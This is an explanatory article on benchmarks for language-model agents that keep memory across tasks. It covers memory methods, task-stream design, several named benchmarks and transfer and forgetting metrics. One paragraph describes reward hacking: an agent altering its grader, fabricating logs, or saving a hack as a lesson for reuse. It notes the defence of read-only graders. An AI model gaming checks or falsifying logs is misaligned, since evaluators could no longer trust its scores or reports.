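# Benchmarks for language-model agents that improve over time, and how far to trust them

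## What it means for an agent to improve over time

A language-model agent consists of a language model and the software that runs it, and it works through a job in several steps using tools such as a web browser, a command line or a database. Most agents start every job afresh. Since about 2023, researchers have built agents that keep notes, past transcripts, small programs or edits to their own instructions from one job to the next, in the hope that earlier jobs will help with later ones. The older name for this ability is lifelong or continual learning. *Lifelong Learning of Large Language Model based Agents* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines it as acquiring, integrating and retaining knowledge without losing what was learned earlier. Benchmarks for such agents set a long sequence of tasks and measure whether earlier work improves later work.

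An agent's underlying language model is its *base model*. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, usually stay fixed during a test. Everything around the base model is the *harness*, which in *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes prompts, tools, memory, checking rules and the code that controls each step. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that, with the same base model, the amount of text an agent processes per solved task can differ tenfold between harnesses.

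*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the harness, which the paper calls a scaffold. It separates this pair from the working state of the current job, such as half-finished plans, which normally disappears when the job ends. Whatever the agent carries over to the next job is its *persistent state*, which can be stored in Σ or in θ. An agent that reads an error message and corrects its command two steps later has adapted, but it has not improved over time if nothing outlasts the job. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) makes the same distinction.

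### Three tasks in a stream

A *task stream* is an ordered sequence of tasks given to an agent that keeps its persistent state between them. One complete pass, starting from an empty state, is a *run*. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, built a stream that shows the cycle well. The agent answers 40 plain-English questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon product reviews. The builders disguised the database on purpose: tables have names like `g2_reviews`, a column called `vrf` holds a review's verified status, and prices appear as whole cents for electronics but as dollars with decimals for other product groups. The agent may send up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of that budget it saves. (Their own word for a single question is "instance"; they use "task" for the whole sequence.)

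Suppose an agent keeps a file of notes (the numbers in this example are invented). Its first task is to find the average price of electronics with verified reviews. The agent lists the tables, opens several, and works out what `vrf` means. This takes 12 queries, for a score of (15 − 12)/15 = 0.2. After receiving feedback that the answer was right, the agent updates its state by writing down which tables hold electronics, what `vrf` means, and that prices are in cents.

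Task two is another question about electronics. The agent reads its notes, needs only 3 queries and scores 0.8.

Task three concerns a different product group, where prices are in dollars. The note about cents is now wrong, but the agent follows it and divides by a hundred, and the feedback marks its answer as incorrect. A good update would limit the note to electronics. Leaving it unchanged would be a bad update, and Asawa and colleagues saw frontier systems do roughly this, keeping early wrong beliefs despite the feedback.

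If the tester wipes the notes before every question, the same agent has to explore from scratch 40 times. This setup is the *stateless baseline*. The *gain* is the agent's score with persistent state minus its baseline score on the same tasks. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) makes this comparison on a sequence of AI research tasks. One agent resumes its old session and workspace for each task, while the other gets a new session and a clean workspace. Both have the same model, environment, time budget and grading. The comparison leaves out the first task because neither agent has earlier work to resume.

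### How the main methods keep experience

The simplest method is to keep everything. Asawa and colleagues' most basic agent carries the whole conversation from earlier questions into the next one and cuts it only when it exceeds the context window, the limit on how much text the model can read at once. In their tests this agent beat the purpose-built memory systems, so it is a useful baseline for judging claims about more elaborate designs. But the conversation grows long, and *LifelongAgentBench* (2025) reports that replaying past experience takes a lot of memory and context, especially on long tasks.

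Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025), in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, also store whole transcripts but show the model only a few. Their agent saves the transcript of each successful attempt. Before each later decision, it looks up the stored passages closest to its current situation and places them in the prompt as worked examples. On ALFWorld, a text environment where the agent moves around and handles objects, the success rate rose from 73% to 89%. They leave out failed transcripts because these mix good steps with bad ones without marking which are which. Successful transcripts had a milder version of this problem. Some contained bad decisions that had not prevented success, and later tasks that used those transcripts as examples failed.

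*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes a web-browsing agent that reuses routines drawn from its earlier tasks. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded. If it judges the attempt successful, the model turns the transcript into one or more workflows, each a short description followed by steps. Each workflow is meant to cover only part of the task, with placeholders for specifics, so an order for dry cat food yields a general routine for finding a product, with a slot for its name. The workflows are then added to the agent's prompt for later tasks on the same website. New workflows can also build on earlier ones. On a map site, the agent first learned to find a place by its name, and later used that routine as the start of one for getting a place's zip code.

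Agent Workflow Memory discards failures, but *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also draws lessons from them. After each task, a model judges the attempt without seeing the true answer. It then extracts several short lessons, which are strategies if it judged the attempt a success and pitfalls if it judged it a failure. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a body, and the system simply appends it to the store. For a new task, the system converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near each other, and copies the lessons from the nearest past tasks into the agent's instructions.

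Learning from failures as well as successes raised ReasoningBank's success rate from 46.5% to 49.7% on the shopping tasks of WebArena, a web-navigation benchmark, but lowered Agent Workflow Memory's from 44.4% to 42.2%. ReasoningBank drew its lessons using a judge's verdicts on whether each attempt had succeeded, and these matched the true outcome only 72.7% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of 70% to 90% accuracy and found little difference in the results. This is reassuring for ReasoningBank on these tasks, but it doesn't show that every memory that relies on its own verdicts would tolerate such errors.

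A growing set of lessons needs editing, and the editing can reduce an agent's accuracy. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined an agent whose model rewrote all of its notes at every step. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent reached with no notes.

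Their own method, ACE, edits a playbook of separate entries instead of rewriting it in full. Each entry has an identifier and a count of how often it helped or harmed. The base model plays three roles in turn. The Generator attempts the task and flags which entries were useful or misleading, the Reflector draws lessons from the transcript, and the Curator turns those lessons into a few new or amended entries. Ordinary code, not a language model, merges these into the playbook, and a further step prunes entries that mean nearly the same thing.

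Other agents store procedures they can call. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) defines a *skill* as a reusable procedure in any form, such as a function, written instructions, or a folder of files. *Voyager* (2023), an agent that plays Minecraft, is an early example. It picks a task, retrieves related skills, writes code, runs it, and revises it for up to four rounds using error messages and a critique. It adds the code to its library only if the model's check finds that the task succeeded. A common format for skills today is a folder containing a SKILL.md file. As *EvoSkill* (2026) explains, the agent loads only a brief description of each skill at the start and opens the full instructions when needed, so a large library takes up little context.

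People still write most of these skills by hand, and an agent that does well with skills somebody else wrote has learned nothing from its own work. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) tests the skills that agents write themselves. It has five streams of 100 subtasks. After each subtask, the agent receives feedback and may create or change skills.

Harness editing goes further and changes the code that controls the agent. In Self-Harness, the agent first works through a set of tasks with its weights fixed. The system groups the failed transcripts by cause, and the same model proposes several small edits aimed at particular causes. An edit is kept if it raises the pass rate on at least one of two task sets and lowers it on neither. The edits that are kept can be mundane, and those in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026) include a warning when time is running out, a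 reminder when the agent is about to submit an empty patch, and a prompt to check function names against the repository before first submitting.

Weight updates change θ. The agent's attempts become training material, in the form of rewards, comparisons between attempts or labels the model made itself, and a training procedure adjusts the weights to fit it. Ren and colleagues describe weight updates as slower and more expensive than harness changes, with more stable effects that spread across everything the model does; a harness change is easier to undo. Training on new material can also damage older abilities, which machine-learning researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Forgetting*, a loss of performance on earlier kinds of task after learning from later ones, can also happen without a weight change, for example when an agent shrinks 18,282 tokens of notes to 122.

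### Four claims that go by the name of improvement

**An agent can do better on a retry of the same task.** In Reflexion, a 2023 method, the agent fails, writes a comment on what went wrong, tries again and succeeds. *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025) argues that Reflexion and similar methods build their context for a single interaction, so knowledge does not accumulate. A second attempt also helps without any learning. If an agent solves a task 40% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of two succeeds is 1 − 0.6² = 64%. Sarukkai and colleagues compared their stored examples with extra attempts and found that the examples helped about as much as giving the original agent two or three tries at each task.

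An agent can get better on later tasks in a stream if experience with some tasks helps with different ones, an effect called *transfer*. Many WebArena tasks come from shared templates, so an agent can solve one task by almost copying the workflow from another. Wang and colleagues therefore reran their agent on a subset with only one task per template. It solved 33.2%, against 20.5% for a comparable agent without workflows (both using GPT-4, in 2024), so copying within templates does not explain the whole advantage.

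An agent may perform better after its code or instructions are revised than the previous version did. If human engineers made the revision, the product improved but the agent learned nothing. It also matters whether the improvement came from the harness or the base model, and *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists separating the two as an open problem.

An agent can improve because its base model was replaced. This is not learning by the agent, since the model's makers trained it elsewhere and even an agent with an empty memory benefits immediately. The gain can be large enough to be mistaken for learning. In Ouyang and colleagues' WebArena tests, switching an agent with no memory from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 2.5 Pro raised its success rate by 6.2 points, from 40.5% to 46.7%. Adding ReasoningBank, a memory system, to the Flash agent raised its success rate by 8.3 points. If an agent is retested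 after six months with both accumulated notes and a new model, the tester needs the new model's score without the notes to tell whether the notes helped. Updating the model's weights using the agent's own attempts is different, because the agent's experience supplies the training material.

### Why an ordinary benchmark cannot test these claims

An ordinary benchmark runs each task independently from a clean start and averages the results. Task order makes no difference, and anything the agent wrote down during one task is erased before the next, so the score can't show whether the agent improved from task to task. Running the same tasks in sequence with memory switched on does not fix this. Asawa and colleagues point out that benchmark designers choose tasks to be diverse and independent, so one task contains little that could help with the next, and a strong enough model can do well on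 all of them without learning anything. When this year's agent scores higher than last year's, an ordinary benchmark provides no way to determine whether the gain came from the agent's experience, an engineer's changes or a new base model.

A proper task stream makes it possible to observe learning, but scores can still rise for other reasons. *Distribution shift* is a change over time in the mix, difficulty or conditions of the tasks. If the easy tasks come late in a stream, even an agent with no memory will score higher as the stream goes on. Shift can also hide learning. Halfway through the database stream, a migration renames tables and reformats columns, so notes that were correct become wrong. An agent that chooses its own practice goals could also look better by choosing easier ones, so Jiang requires that the test goals come from a source outside the agent's control.

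*Reward hacking* means raising the measured score without doing the intended task. For example, a call-centre worker whose manager counts finished calls can hang up on difficult customers. A self-improving coding agent might alter the program that grades it or fabricate its logs, so Shah and Kathrotia want grading scripts and logs kept in read-only storage outside the agent's workspace. Persistent state makes reward hacking harder to detect, because an agent that finds a hack in task 5 can save it as a lesson and use it through task 100. Its scores will then rise much as they would if it were learning to do the tasks.

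## Building a task sequence that can be learned from

The designer of a task stream decides how much the early tasks can help with the later ones. The easier way to build one is to take an existing dataset, fix the order of its questions and let the agent keep its notes from one question to the next. The other way is to write tasks that deliberately share something, such as a set of commands, a database or a hidden rule. Asawa and colleagues did this in Continual Learning Bench. They disguised its database, so even a strong model has something to learn.

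The builder also chooses the feedback. After each task the agent might receive nothing, a right-or-wrong verdict, an error message or the full correct answer, and a richer message gives it more to store. (Feedback that reveals the true outcome also complicates the comparison with a stateless baseline, which can't carry it forward.)

Which notes are worth keeping depends on whether the environment resets between tasks. If each task uses a new database, notes about the old one's tables are useless later, and only general know-how can carry over. If the same database stays, facts about it become valuable, but damage to it also lasts, so an agent that deletes a table in task 5 may fail task 9 because of it.

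### Putting an existing dataset in order

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2024) built *StreamBench* by shuffling seven public datasets with a fixed random seed. They believed it was the first benchmark to test agents on streams across many kinds of task. Three of the datasets contain plain-English questions that the agent must translate into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The others cover Python programming, calls to outside tools, medical diagnosis, and questions whose answers draw on several documents. After each answer, the agent learned only whether the answer was right. Wu and colleagues chose this signal because a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is easy to collect from users, while a full correct answer is expensive.

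One of their methods stored only the answers that the feedback confirmed and showed the agent the most similar ones as examples. Averaged over three inexpensive models of the time (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku), it raised accuracy on medical diagnosis from 52.9% to 70.6%, but on Python only from 37.7% to 41.3%. This may be because diagnoses repeat much more than the programming questions, which come from Stack Overflow. The diagnosis stream has 1,764 patients and 49 possible diagnoses, an average of 36 patients per diagnosis, so a stored case has a good chance of matching a later one.

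Accuracy on the multi-document questions rose from 48.5% to 54.8%, but a few fixed worked examples, with no learning, gave 53.1%. Most of the improvement was therefore possible without a stream.

The scores are now out of date, but the dependence on repetition appeared again a year later. In *Evo-Memory*, Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025) also turned existing datasets into streams, from competition mathematics to household chores in ALFWorld, and told the agent after each task whether it had succeeded. Their own agent, ReMem, can pause during a task to reason or to discard retrieved memories that look unhelpful. Its advantage over a plain history baseline tended to be larger on datasets whose tasks were more alike, as measured by the distance between each task's embedding and the dataset's centre. The correlation was 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.56 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though these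 figures are rough because the benchmark has only about ten datasets.

With Claude, ReMem's success rate on ALFWorld was 0.92, against 0.50 for the history baseline. But on the 2025 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition, ReMem solved about four of 30, while the baseline solved about seven (0.13 against 0.23). Each AIME problem is meant to need its own idea, so the previous one may contain little to reuse.

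A good deal of ReMem's lead over the plain baseline probably comes from better reasoning within each task rather than from memory of earlier ones. Averaged over the four interactive environments, Claude's success rate was 0.24 with the baseline and 0.78 with ReMem. But it was 0.57 with ReAct, a way of prompting that alternates reasoning and action without storing anything for later tasks.

Wei and colleagues also plot cumulative success over the interactive streams and label the plots "not learning curves". The label is right, because the order of easy and hard tasks also affects the shape of such a curve.

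### Writing tasks that share skills

*LifelongAgentBench*, from May 2025, is the most detailed early attempt to create the overlap deliberately. It contains 500 database tasks, 500 operating-system tasks and 396 tasks on a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between entities. Each task has a list of skills. The database tasks draw on 22 SQL skills, such as filtering rows, sorting by one column or nesting one query inside another. The operating-system tasks draw on 29 skills, each a command in Bash, the usual Linux command language. The knowledge-graph skills are operations such as following a relation, intersecting two sets and counting.

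To make a database task, the builders' program picked some skills, with rare ones more likely to be chosen. The language model DeepSeek-R1 then generated a query to match them. The program ran the query on a synthetic database and threw out invalid or inconsistent tasks. The builders kept 500 of 1,306 candidates, with every skill appearing at least 20 times, and inspected a random tenth by hand.

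The benchmark measures how related two tasks are by the skills they share. Suppose task *m* has *a* skills, task *n* has *b*, and they have *k* in common. The shared proportions are *k/a* and *k/b*, and the overlap is their harmonic mean:

overlap = 2(*k/a*)(*k/b*) / (*k/a* + *k/b*) = 2*k* / (*a* + *b*)

Two of the published sample tasks illustrate how the overlap is calculated. The first is to list the vehicles currently available, sorted by price. It requires three skills: selecting data, filtering on one condition and sorting by one column. The second is to find the seat numbers whose highest and lowest ticket prices differ by more than 50, sort the results and keep five rows. It requires seven skills. The tasks share selecting and sorting, which make up 2/3 of the first task's skills and 2/7 of the second's, so the overlap is 4/10 = 0.4.

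This number measures how similar two reference solutions are, not how much solving one task would help with the other. The hard parts of the seat task are grouping tickets by seat and computing the price gap, and the vehicle task requires neither. The number also gives selecting data, which almost every question needs, the same weight as a nested query. High overlap makes transfer possible, but we need the agent's scores to tell whether any occurs.

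The builders also kept only operating-system tasks that need 9 to 12 commands, because preliminary tests had shown little benefit from past experience on shorter ones. This selection is reasonable if the aim is a task sequence that agents can learn from, but it may make the measured benefit larger than it would be on an ordinary mix of system-administration jobs.

Grading is automatic. For a question about the data, the grader compares the submitted rows with the reference answer. For a task that changes the data, it computes a hash (a short fingerprint of the contents) of the final database and compares it with a stored hash. Each operating-system task has its own checking script.

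Automatic grading still needs auditing, as one published transcript shows. The agent has to list insurance policies by date, skipping five and returning the next ten. Its first query returns too few rows, its second is right, and the agent submits the ten rows it returns. The grader marks this answer wrong. The paper attributes the failure to the mistaken first query, but under the instructions the final answer is what should be judged. A faulty reference answer, or several policies with the same date, seems at least as likely an explanation.

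The harness runs tasks one after another. WebArena and AgentBench, another older benchmark, suggest running tasks in parallel to save time, but then the experience available at task 200 would depend on which process finished first. To reset the environment between tasks, the harness deletes the database tables and replaces the operating-system container. Each database task also gives the table's name and columns in its instructions. An agent therefore has no reason to remember anything about a particular database. The useful things to carry forward are skill in SQL and familiarity with the benchmark's conventions.

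The main way of carrying experience in these tests is replay. Before each task, the system puts the transcripts of the most recent successful tasks into the prompt. It picks them by recency, so it makes no use of the skill overlap that the builders worked to create. These are the success rates on the database tasks, by number of replayed transcripts:

| Replayed transcripts | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B |
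|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| 16 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 0.77 | 0.88 | – | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| 64 | 0.78 | 0.90 | – | – | – |

A dash means the run exhausted the computer's memory. Llama-3.1-8B gained much less in the other environments. On operating-system tasks, its score rose from 0.43 to 0.50 with 4 or 16 transcripts but fell to 0.42 with 32. On knowledge-graph tasks, it rose from 0.28 to 0.35 with one transcript and to 0.33 with four.

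On the knowledge-graph tasks, replaying 16 transcripts raised the score from 0.48 to 0.84 for tasks that need two actions, but only from 0.04 to 0.08 for tasks that need seven. Every score for lengths two to eight is a multiple of 0.02, which suggests 50 tasks per length, and seven groups of 50 plus the 46 longest tasks add up to the full 396. If so, the gain at length seven amounts to two tasks.

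### SQL or the answer format?

Llama-3.1-8B's climb from 0.19 to 0.78 is the most striking result in the benchmark, but the model probably did not learn SQL from its own successes. Qwen2.5-7B is slightly smaller and scores 0.74 with no replay. QwQ-32B scores 0.29 while Qwen2.5-32B scores 0.82, though both models are the same size and come from the same developer. Ignorance of SQL is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

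The benchmark's rules suggest another explanation. The agent has three turns, and it must announce each action with a fixed phrase and put its SQL on one line inside a code block, with one statement per turn. A reply that matches none of the permitted patterns fails at once. In one documented failure, the agent wrote a correct command to insert a payment record but failed because it left out the code block. A replayed success shows the whole procedure done correctly, whatever its SQL is about. QwQ-32B is a reasoning model, and *LifelongAgentBench* notes that such models tend to write long, redundant output that can confuse the environment.

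Llama-3.1-8B gains 54 points from the first four transcripts and only 5 from the next 60, which is also consistent with it mainly learning the format. A single task is enough to show the format, while four recent tasks are too few to cover 22 SQL skills in all their combinations.

Some evidence suggests that replaying transcripts teaches more than the format. In a breakdown by difficulty, replaying eight transcripts raised the success rate on hard database tasks from 0.49 to 0.62, but on easy ones only from 0.70 to 0.75, and knowing the format should help with both. The breakdown is hard to interpret, though. Medium tasks fell slightly, from 0.56 to 0.54, and the results seem to come from a different setting, since no model in the table above has a no-replay score between 0.49 and 0.70. Llama-3.1-70B's slower rise from 0.81 to 0.90 could reflect better SQL or just fewer slips.

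The harness already labels each failure as a format violation, a wrong answer, a task that ran out of turns or a prompt that grew too long. The count of each at every level of replay would help readers most, but the paper illustrates the labels with individual cases instead. Suppose, for illustration, that Llama-3.1-8B always gets 80% of its well-formed answers right. A rise in well-formed answers from 24% to 98% would then account for the entire increase in its score, with no improvement in its SQL.

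A tester with access to the benchmark could also give the stateless agent one fixed, hand-written transcript containing a trivial query. If its score rises to about 0.7, agents were mostly learning the format from the stream. Another test would compare replaying only successes that share many skills with the current task against replaying only those that share none except basic selection. Equal scores would again suggest that the gains come from learning the format, while a clear advantage for the high-overlap successes would be the best evidence that SQL knowledge transfers.

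Learning a format from experience is still learning, and it is useful for an agent to pick up a company's reporting conventions after one job. But a line or two in the instructions might have achieved the same, and the result is little evidence of whether the agent will keep improving. Qwen2.5-32B, which starts at 0.82, has less to gain and does worse with every amount of replay tested (0.71 to 0.77). The old transcripts may just distract a model that already follows the rules.

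The paper also reports different scores for what appears to be the same setting. In the main results, Llama-3.1-8B scores 0.41 with one replayed transcript. In a later table, which introduces a method called group self-consistency, it scores 0.51 in the same environment, also with one transcript and no grouping. The baselines differ too (0.19 and 0.16), as do the scores with 16 transcripts (0.75 and 0.61). The paper doesn't explain these differences, although its framework is supposed to behave identically under a fixed random seed.

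The discrepancy affects the paper's conclusion about group self-consistency, which splits the replayed transcripts into groups, runs the model once with each group and takes a vote. With 16 transcripts in 16 groups, Llama-3.1-8B scores 0.75, which is 14 points above the ungrouped 0.61 in the same table. But the main table also reports 0.75 for 16 transcripts without grouping. Until somebody explains the difference, the accuracy gain from voting on these tasks is uncertain. The reduction in prompt length is clearer, from about 17,900 tokens to 2,900 per prompt, though the model has to answer 16 times.

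*LifelongAgentBench* also presents its task design as a way to analyse forgetting, but the only metric it reports is the success rate. It does not retest the agent on earlier kinds of task after the agent has worked on later ones. The average success rate could therefore stay steady while the agent gains recent skills and loses old ones.

### A world that remembers what the agent did

Resetting the environment keeps tasks comparable, but real work environments seldom reset. *Building Self-Evolving Agents via Experience-Driven Lifelong Learning* (Cai, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduces StuLife, a benchmark that simulates a student's time at college, from learning the regulations and choosing courses to sitting final exams. Tasks depend on earlier ones, and the simulated world keeps changing in response to what the agent does. Time passes, resources become more or less available, and the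 student's relationship with an advisor can develop. The agent must also act without a prompt when something is due. GPT-5, the best model in the paper's tests, scored 17.9 out of 100.

That result dates from 2025, and it did not measure learning alone. An agent can score badly because it forgot a rule, never took the initiative to attend a class, or made an early mistake that closed off later opportunities. Cai and colleagues report weaknesses in both memory and initiative, but the total score does not separate the two.

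A persistent world also makes the stateless baseline harder to construct. If the world resets between tasks, agents with and without notes face the same tasks. In StuLife, two agents that choose different courses in the first term face different second terms. For a fair comparison, a tester could save the state of the world at several points and run an agent with notes and one without from each saved state. This requires more runs and leaves out the later benefit of good early choices.

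### Tasks the model already knows

A language model has seen a great deal of SQL, Python and Bash before its first task. If its scores rise, the agent may have learned something new from the stream, or an old transcript may have prompted it to use something it knew from pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. The stateless baseline only partly separates the two. Subtracting it removes what the model can do without help, but an ability from pretraining that appears only after the model has seen an example still counts as gain.

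*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to most earlier benchmarks, including the three already described that reuse datasets or build on SQL and Bash, and also to SWE-Bench-CL (Joshi and colleagues, 2025), which tests learning across successive coding issues. Coding issues from a single project work well as a task sequence because what an agent learns about the code while fixing one bug can help with the next. But if the project is public, the model may have read the code, and perhaps the fix, during training. An agent that goes straight to the right file on its tenth issue could be using its notes or its pretraining.

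A company that wants to know whether a memory system improves an agent's SQL work may not care whether the agent learns something new from the memory or is only reminded of what it already knows. The distinction matters a great deal for a claim that an agent can learn an unfamiliar job, because the agent will have no existing knowledge of that job to draw on.

Learn2Play Bench addresses the problem with 20 text games whose rules are new or run against common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and working hard does not. The agent sees a goal and a list of possible actions, but not the game's code. It plays an episode, receives a score and plays again. It plays five episodes of each normal game and ten of each of the five hardest, with three independent trials per game. Counterintuitive rules are a particularly good test because a model that relies on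 prior knowledge will do the wrong thing.

Ten of the games repeat the same situation in each episode, so they measure improvement on a retry. The other ten test transfer by changing the characters, objects or layout while keeping the central rule fixed. Li and colleagues report that agents can learn more slowly when the situation changes, especially those with weaker base models.

The comparison with a memoryless agent is the most useful result for judging whether the design works. Kimi K3 improved by 0.3 points between its first and last few episodes without any record of earlier ones, and by 16.9 with their full history. Claude Opus 5 lost 5.1 points without memory and gained 11.4 with it. So the scores do not drift upwards by themselves. An agent without memory has no obvious reason to get worse either, so the 5.1-point loss suggests roughly how much chance, or harder situations in later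 episodes, can affect the result.

Kimi K3 did at least as well with the full history as with any memory system tested, on all four of the benchmark's measures. Li and colleagues suggest that a summary can lock in a wrong conclusion, while the original record lets the agent reconsider it. In a game about combining ingredients into gems, one agent wrote itself a rule after a single combination failed, and the rule excluded many others, including one that would have worked. With Opus 5, however, Reflexion's written lessons led to better results than the full history on all four measures, though only slightly better on the two that track improvement.

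Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest peak score of any agent, at 80.1 on the benchmark's normalised scale, compared with 84.3 for the best human player. Averaged over all episodes, Opus 5.5 scored higher than that player, 61.0 to 53.5. Li and colleagues chose the top human players by their peak scores, which favours the humans in the peak comparison.

Even in a game with new rules, an agent's score can fail to reflect what it learned. In one game, the agent must find safe rooms for the guests of a haunted inn. One agent worked out which guests could safely go where, but lost points because it did not plan ahead and left a later guest with no safe room. A tester who wants to know what an agent learned should read its notes or ask it to state the rules, as well as look at its score.

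*S3Gym* (2026) uses seven text games and separates practice from testing more strictly. The agent first explores freely and judges its own attempts, then is evaluated on held-out tasks. It can carry its experience into the test as raw history, as a written summary or through training that changes the model's weights. Improvement was "neither automatic nor uniform". Summaries helped when success depended on a few strategic rules, but often did worse than raw history when it depended on exact details of the situation. Training produced large gains on some games and severe losses on others. This agrees with the mixed results from Learn2Play Bench, so a ranking of memory methods from one kind of stream may not hold in another.

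Invented games have two drawbacks. Success at a game where stealing lunch earns a promotion is weak evidence of success in an accounts department. The games may also become familiar to later models, which can train on them once the games and transcripts of agents playing them are public. New random seeds can change the layout, the characters or some details of the hidden rules, but a model that has read about the game will still know what kind of rule to look for. Anyone who uses such a suite a year after publication should ask the model to describe the rules before its first episode. If it can, that game no longer tests whether the agent can discover them.

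## Choosing the score: level, gain, transfer and forgetting

A run through a task stream produces one score per task, and the tester must choose what to compute from them. The average gives the agent's *level*, meaning how well it does the work overall. Calculating gain also requires the stateless baseline, and calculating transfer or forgetting requires separate scores for each kind of task. These measures can rank agents differently. On one published leaderboard, an agent has more than twice the gain of a rival but less than half the rival's level.

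### The matrix of scores

Researchers who train neural networks on one task after another had measures for this before language-model agents existed. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, test the learner on every task each time it finishes learning one. The results fill a matrix *R*, where *R*(*i*, *j*) is the accuracy on task *j* after learning task *i*. Suppose a learner studies three tasks in the order A, B, C and scored 0.20 on each before it started (the numbers are invented):

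| | Test on A | Test on B | Test on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After learning A | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After learning B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| After learning C | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

*Average accuracy* is the mean of the last row:

(0.50 + 0.65 + 0.85) / 3 = 0.67

*Backward transfer* is the effect of later learning on earlier tasks. For every task except the last, take the final score minus the score right after learning that task, *R*(*T*, *i*) − *R*(*i*, *i*), where *T* is the number of tasks, and average the results:

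[(0.50 − 0.80) + (0.65 − 0.75)] / 2 = −0.20

*Forward transfer* is the effect of earlier learning on tasks still to come. For every task except the first, take the score just before learning it minus the untrained score, *R*(*i* − 1, *i*) − *b*(*i*), and average again:

[(0.30 − 0.20) + (0.40 − 0.20)] / 2 = 0.15

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use "forgetting" to mean large negative backward transfer. Here, forgetting was 0.30 on task A and 0.10 on task B. It is safer to report these losses separately, because an improvement on one old task can cancel a loss on another when they are averaged.

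In one of their experiments, networks learned 20 tasks of recognising handwritten digits, with the digits rotated by a different angle in each task. After five passes over each task's data, an ordinary network had an average accuracy of 0.43 and a backward transfer of −0.40. Separate small networks, one per task, had an average accuracy of 0.67 and a backward transfer of zero. They forgot nothing because training one did not change the others. An agent that never writes a note will also show no forgetting, so backward transfer means little unless the level or the gain is reported with it.

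The matrix can also miss forgetting that happens between tests. *Overcoming the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* shows that a network's accuracy on an old task can drop sharply when training on new material begins, then partly recover. Tests run only between tasks miss the drop because they measure accuracy after the partial recovery.

These measures fit agents badly, mainly because they require retesting every old task. For the 40 database questions in Continual Learning Bench, the full matrix takes 40 × 40 = 1,600 attempts, compared with 80 for one run plus one stateless baseline. The retests also need new questions of the same kind, since an agent that saved its answer to question 3 can pass question 3 again by looking it up. Each retest must run on a copy of the agent's persistent state so that the agent doesn't learn from the test. If the database has changed since question 3, a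 lower score on the old version may just mean that the agent correctly updated its notes.

The untrained score *b* has no direct equivalent either, because an agent starts with an extensively trained base model. The stateless baseline is the natural substitute.

To measure forgetting, a tester can use a much smaller matrix. Testing eight held-out tasks of each of five kinds at three points in the stream takes 120 attempts. Most agent benchmarks don't do even this much testing, and LifelongAgentBench reports only a success rate.

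### What Continual Learning Bench asks of a task

Asawa and colleagues built Continual Learning Bench (CL-Bench) around the comparison with a stateless agent rather than around the matrix. They set three conditions for a task sequence. First, there must be headroom, so an agent should start well below the best possible score, and what it lacks should be specific to the sequence so that a stronger base model can't supply it. Second, the tasks must share some hidden structure that an agent can discover and reuse. Third, the environment must return information that helps with later tasks, such as error messages or test failures.

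The database stream meets all three. Its ten tables hold 50,000 products from each of three product groups, and its odd conventions exist nowhere else. A domain expert wrote 20 questions for the original database and 20 for the migrated version.

The migration is harder to handle than a simple renaming. Electronics products get a new column with updated prices, but the old column stays in place, so an agent that queries it from memory gets an out-of-date price and no error. A new column for verified reviews of office products is only 70% filled. The attributes table for musical instruments gains the suffix "legacy" and loses some rows, and a new table replaces it.

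It is unclear how much warning the agent gets. The paper says the agent must detect the migration, but Asawa said in an August 2026 talk that the model receives notice of it. If it does, the second half of the stream mostly tests whether the agent can work out which notes are out of date, rather than whether it notices the change.

The database stream is one of six sequences, which come from very different kinds of work:

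| Sequence | Length | What the agent can learn | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio spectrum monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels exist, including those now silent | Overlap between reported and true occupied spectrum |
| Codebase adaptation | 19 bug fixes | The layout and tests of two Python projects | Share of a 40-step budget saved, zero if unsolved |
| Cohort studies | 20 datasets | How patient traits affect survival with a fictional disease | Improvement over a crude forecast, in bits |
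| Database exploration | 40 questions | Table structure and data conventions | Share of 15 queries saved, zero if wrong |
| Poker | 120 hands | The fixed habits of three opponents | Profit per hand |
| Sales prediction | 12 years | Growth rates of furniture sales in three cities | 1 minus total error as a share of total sales |

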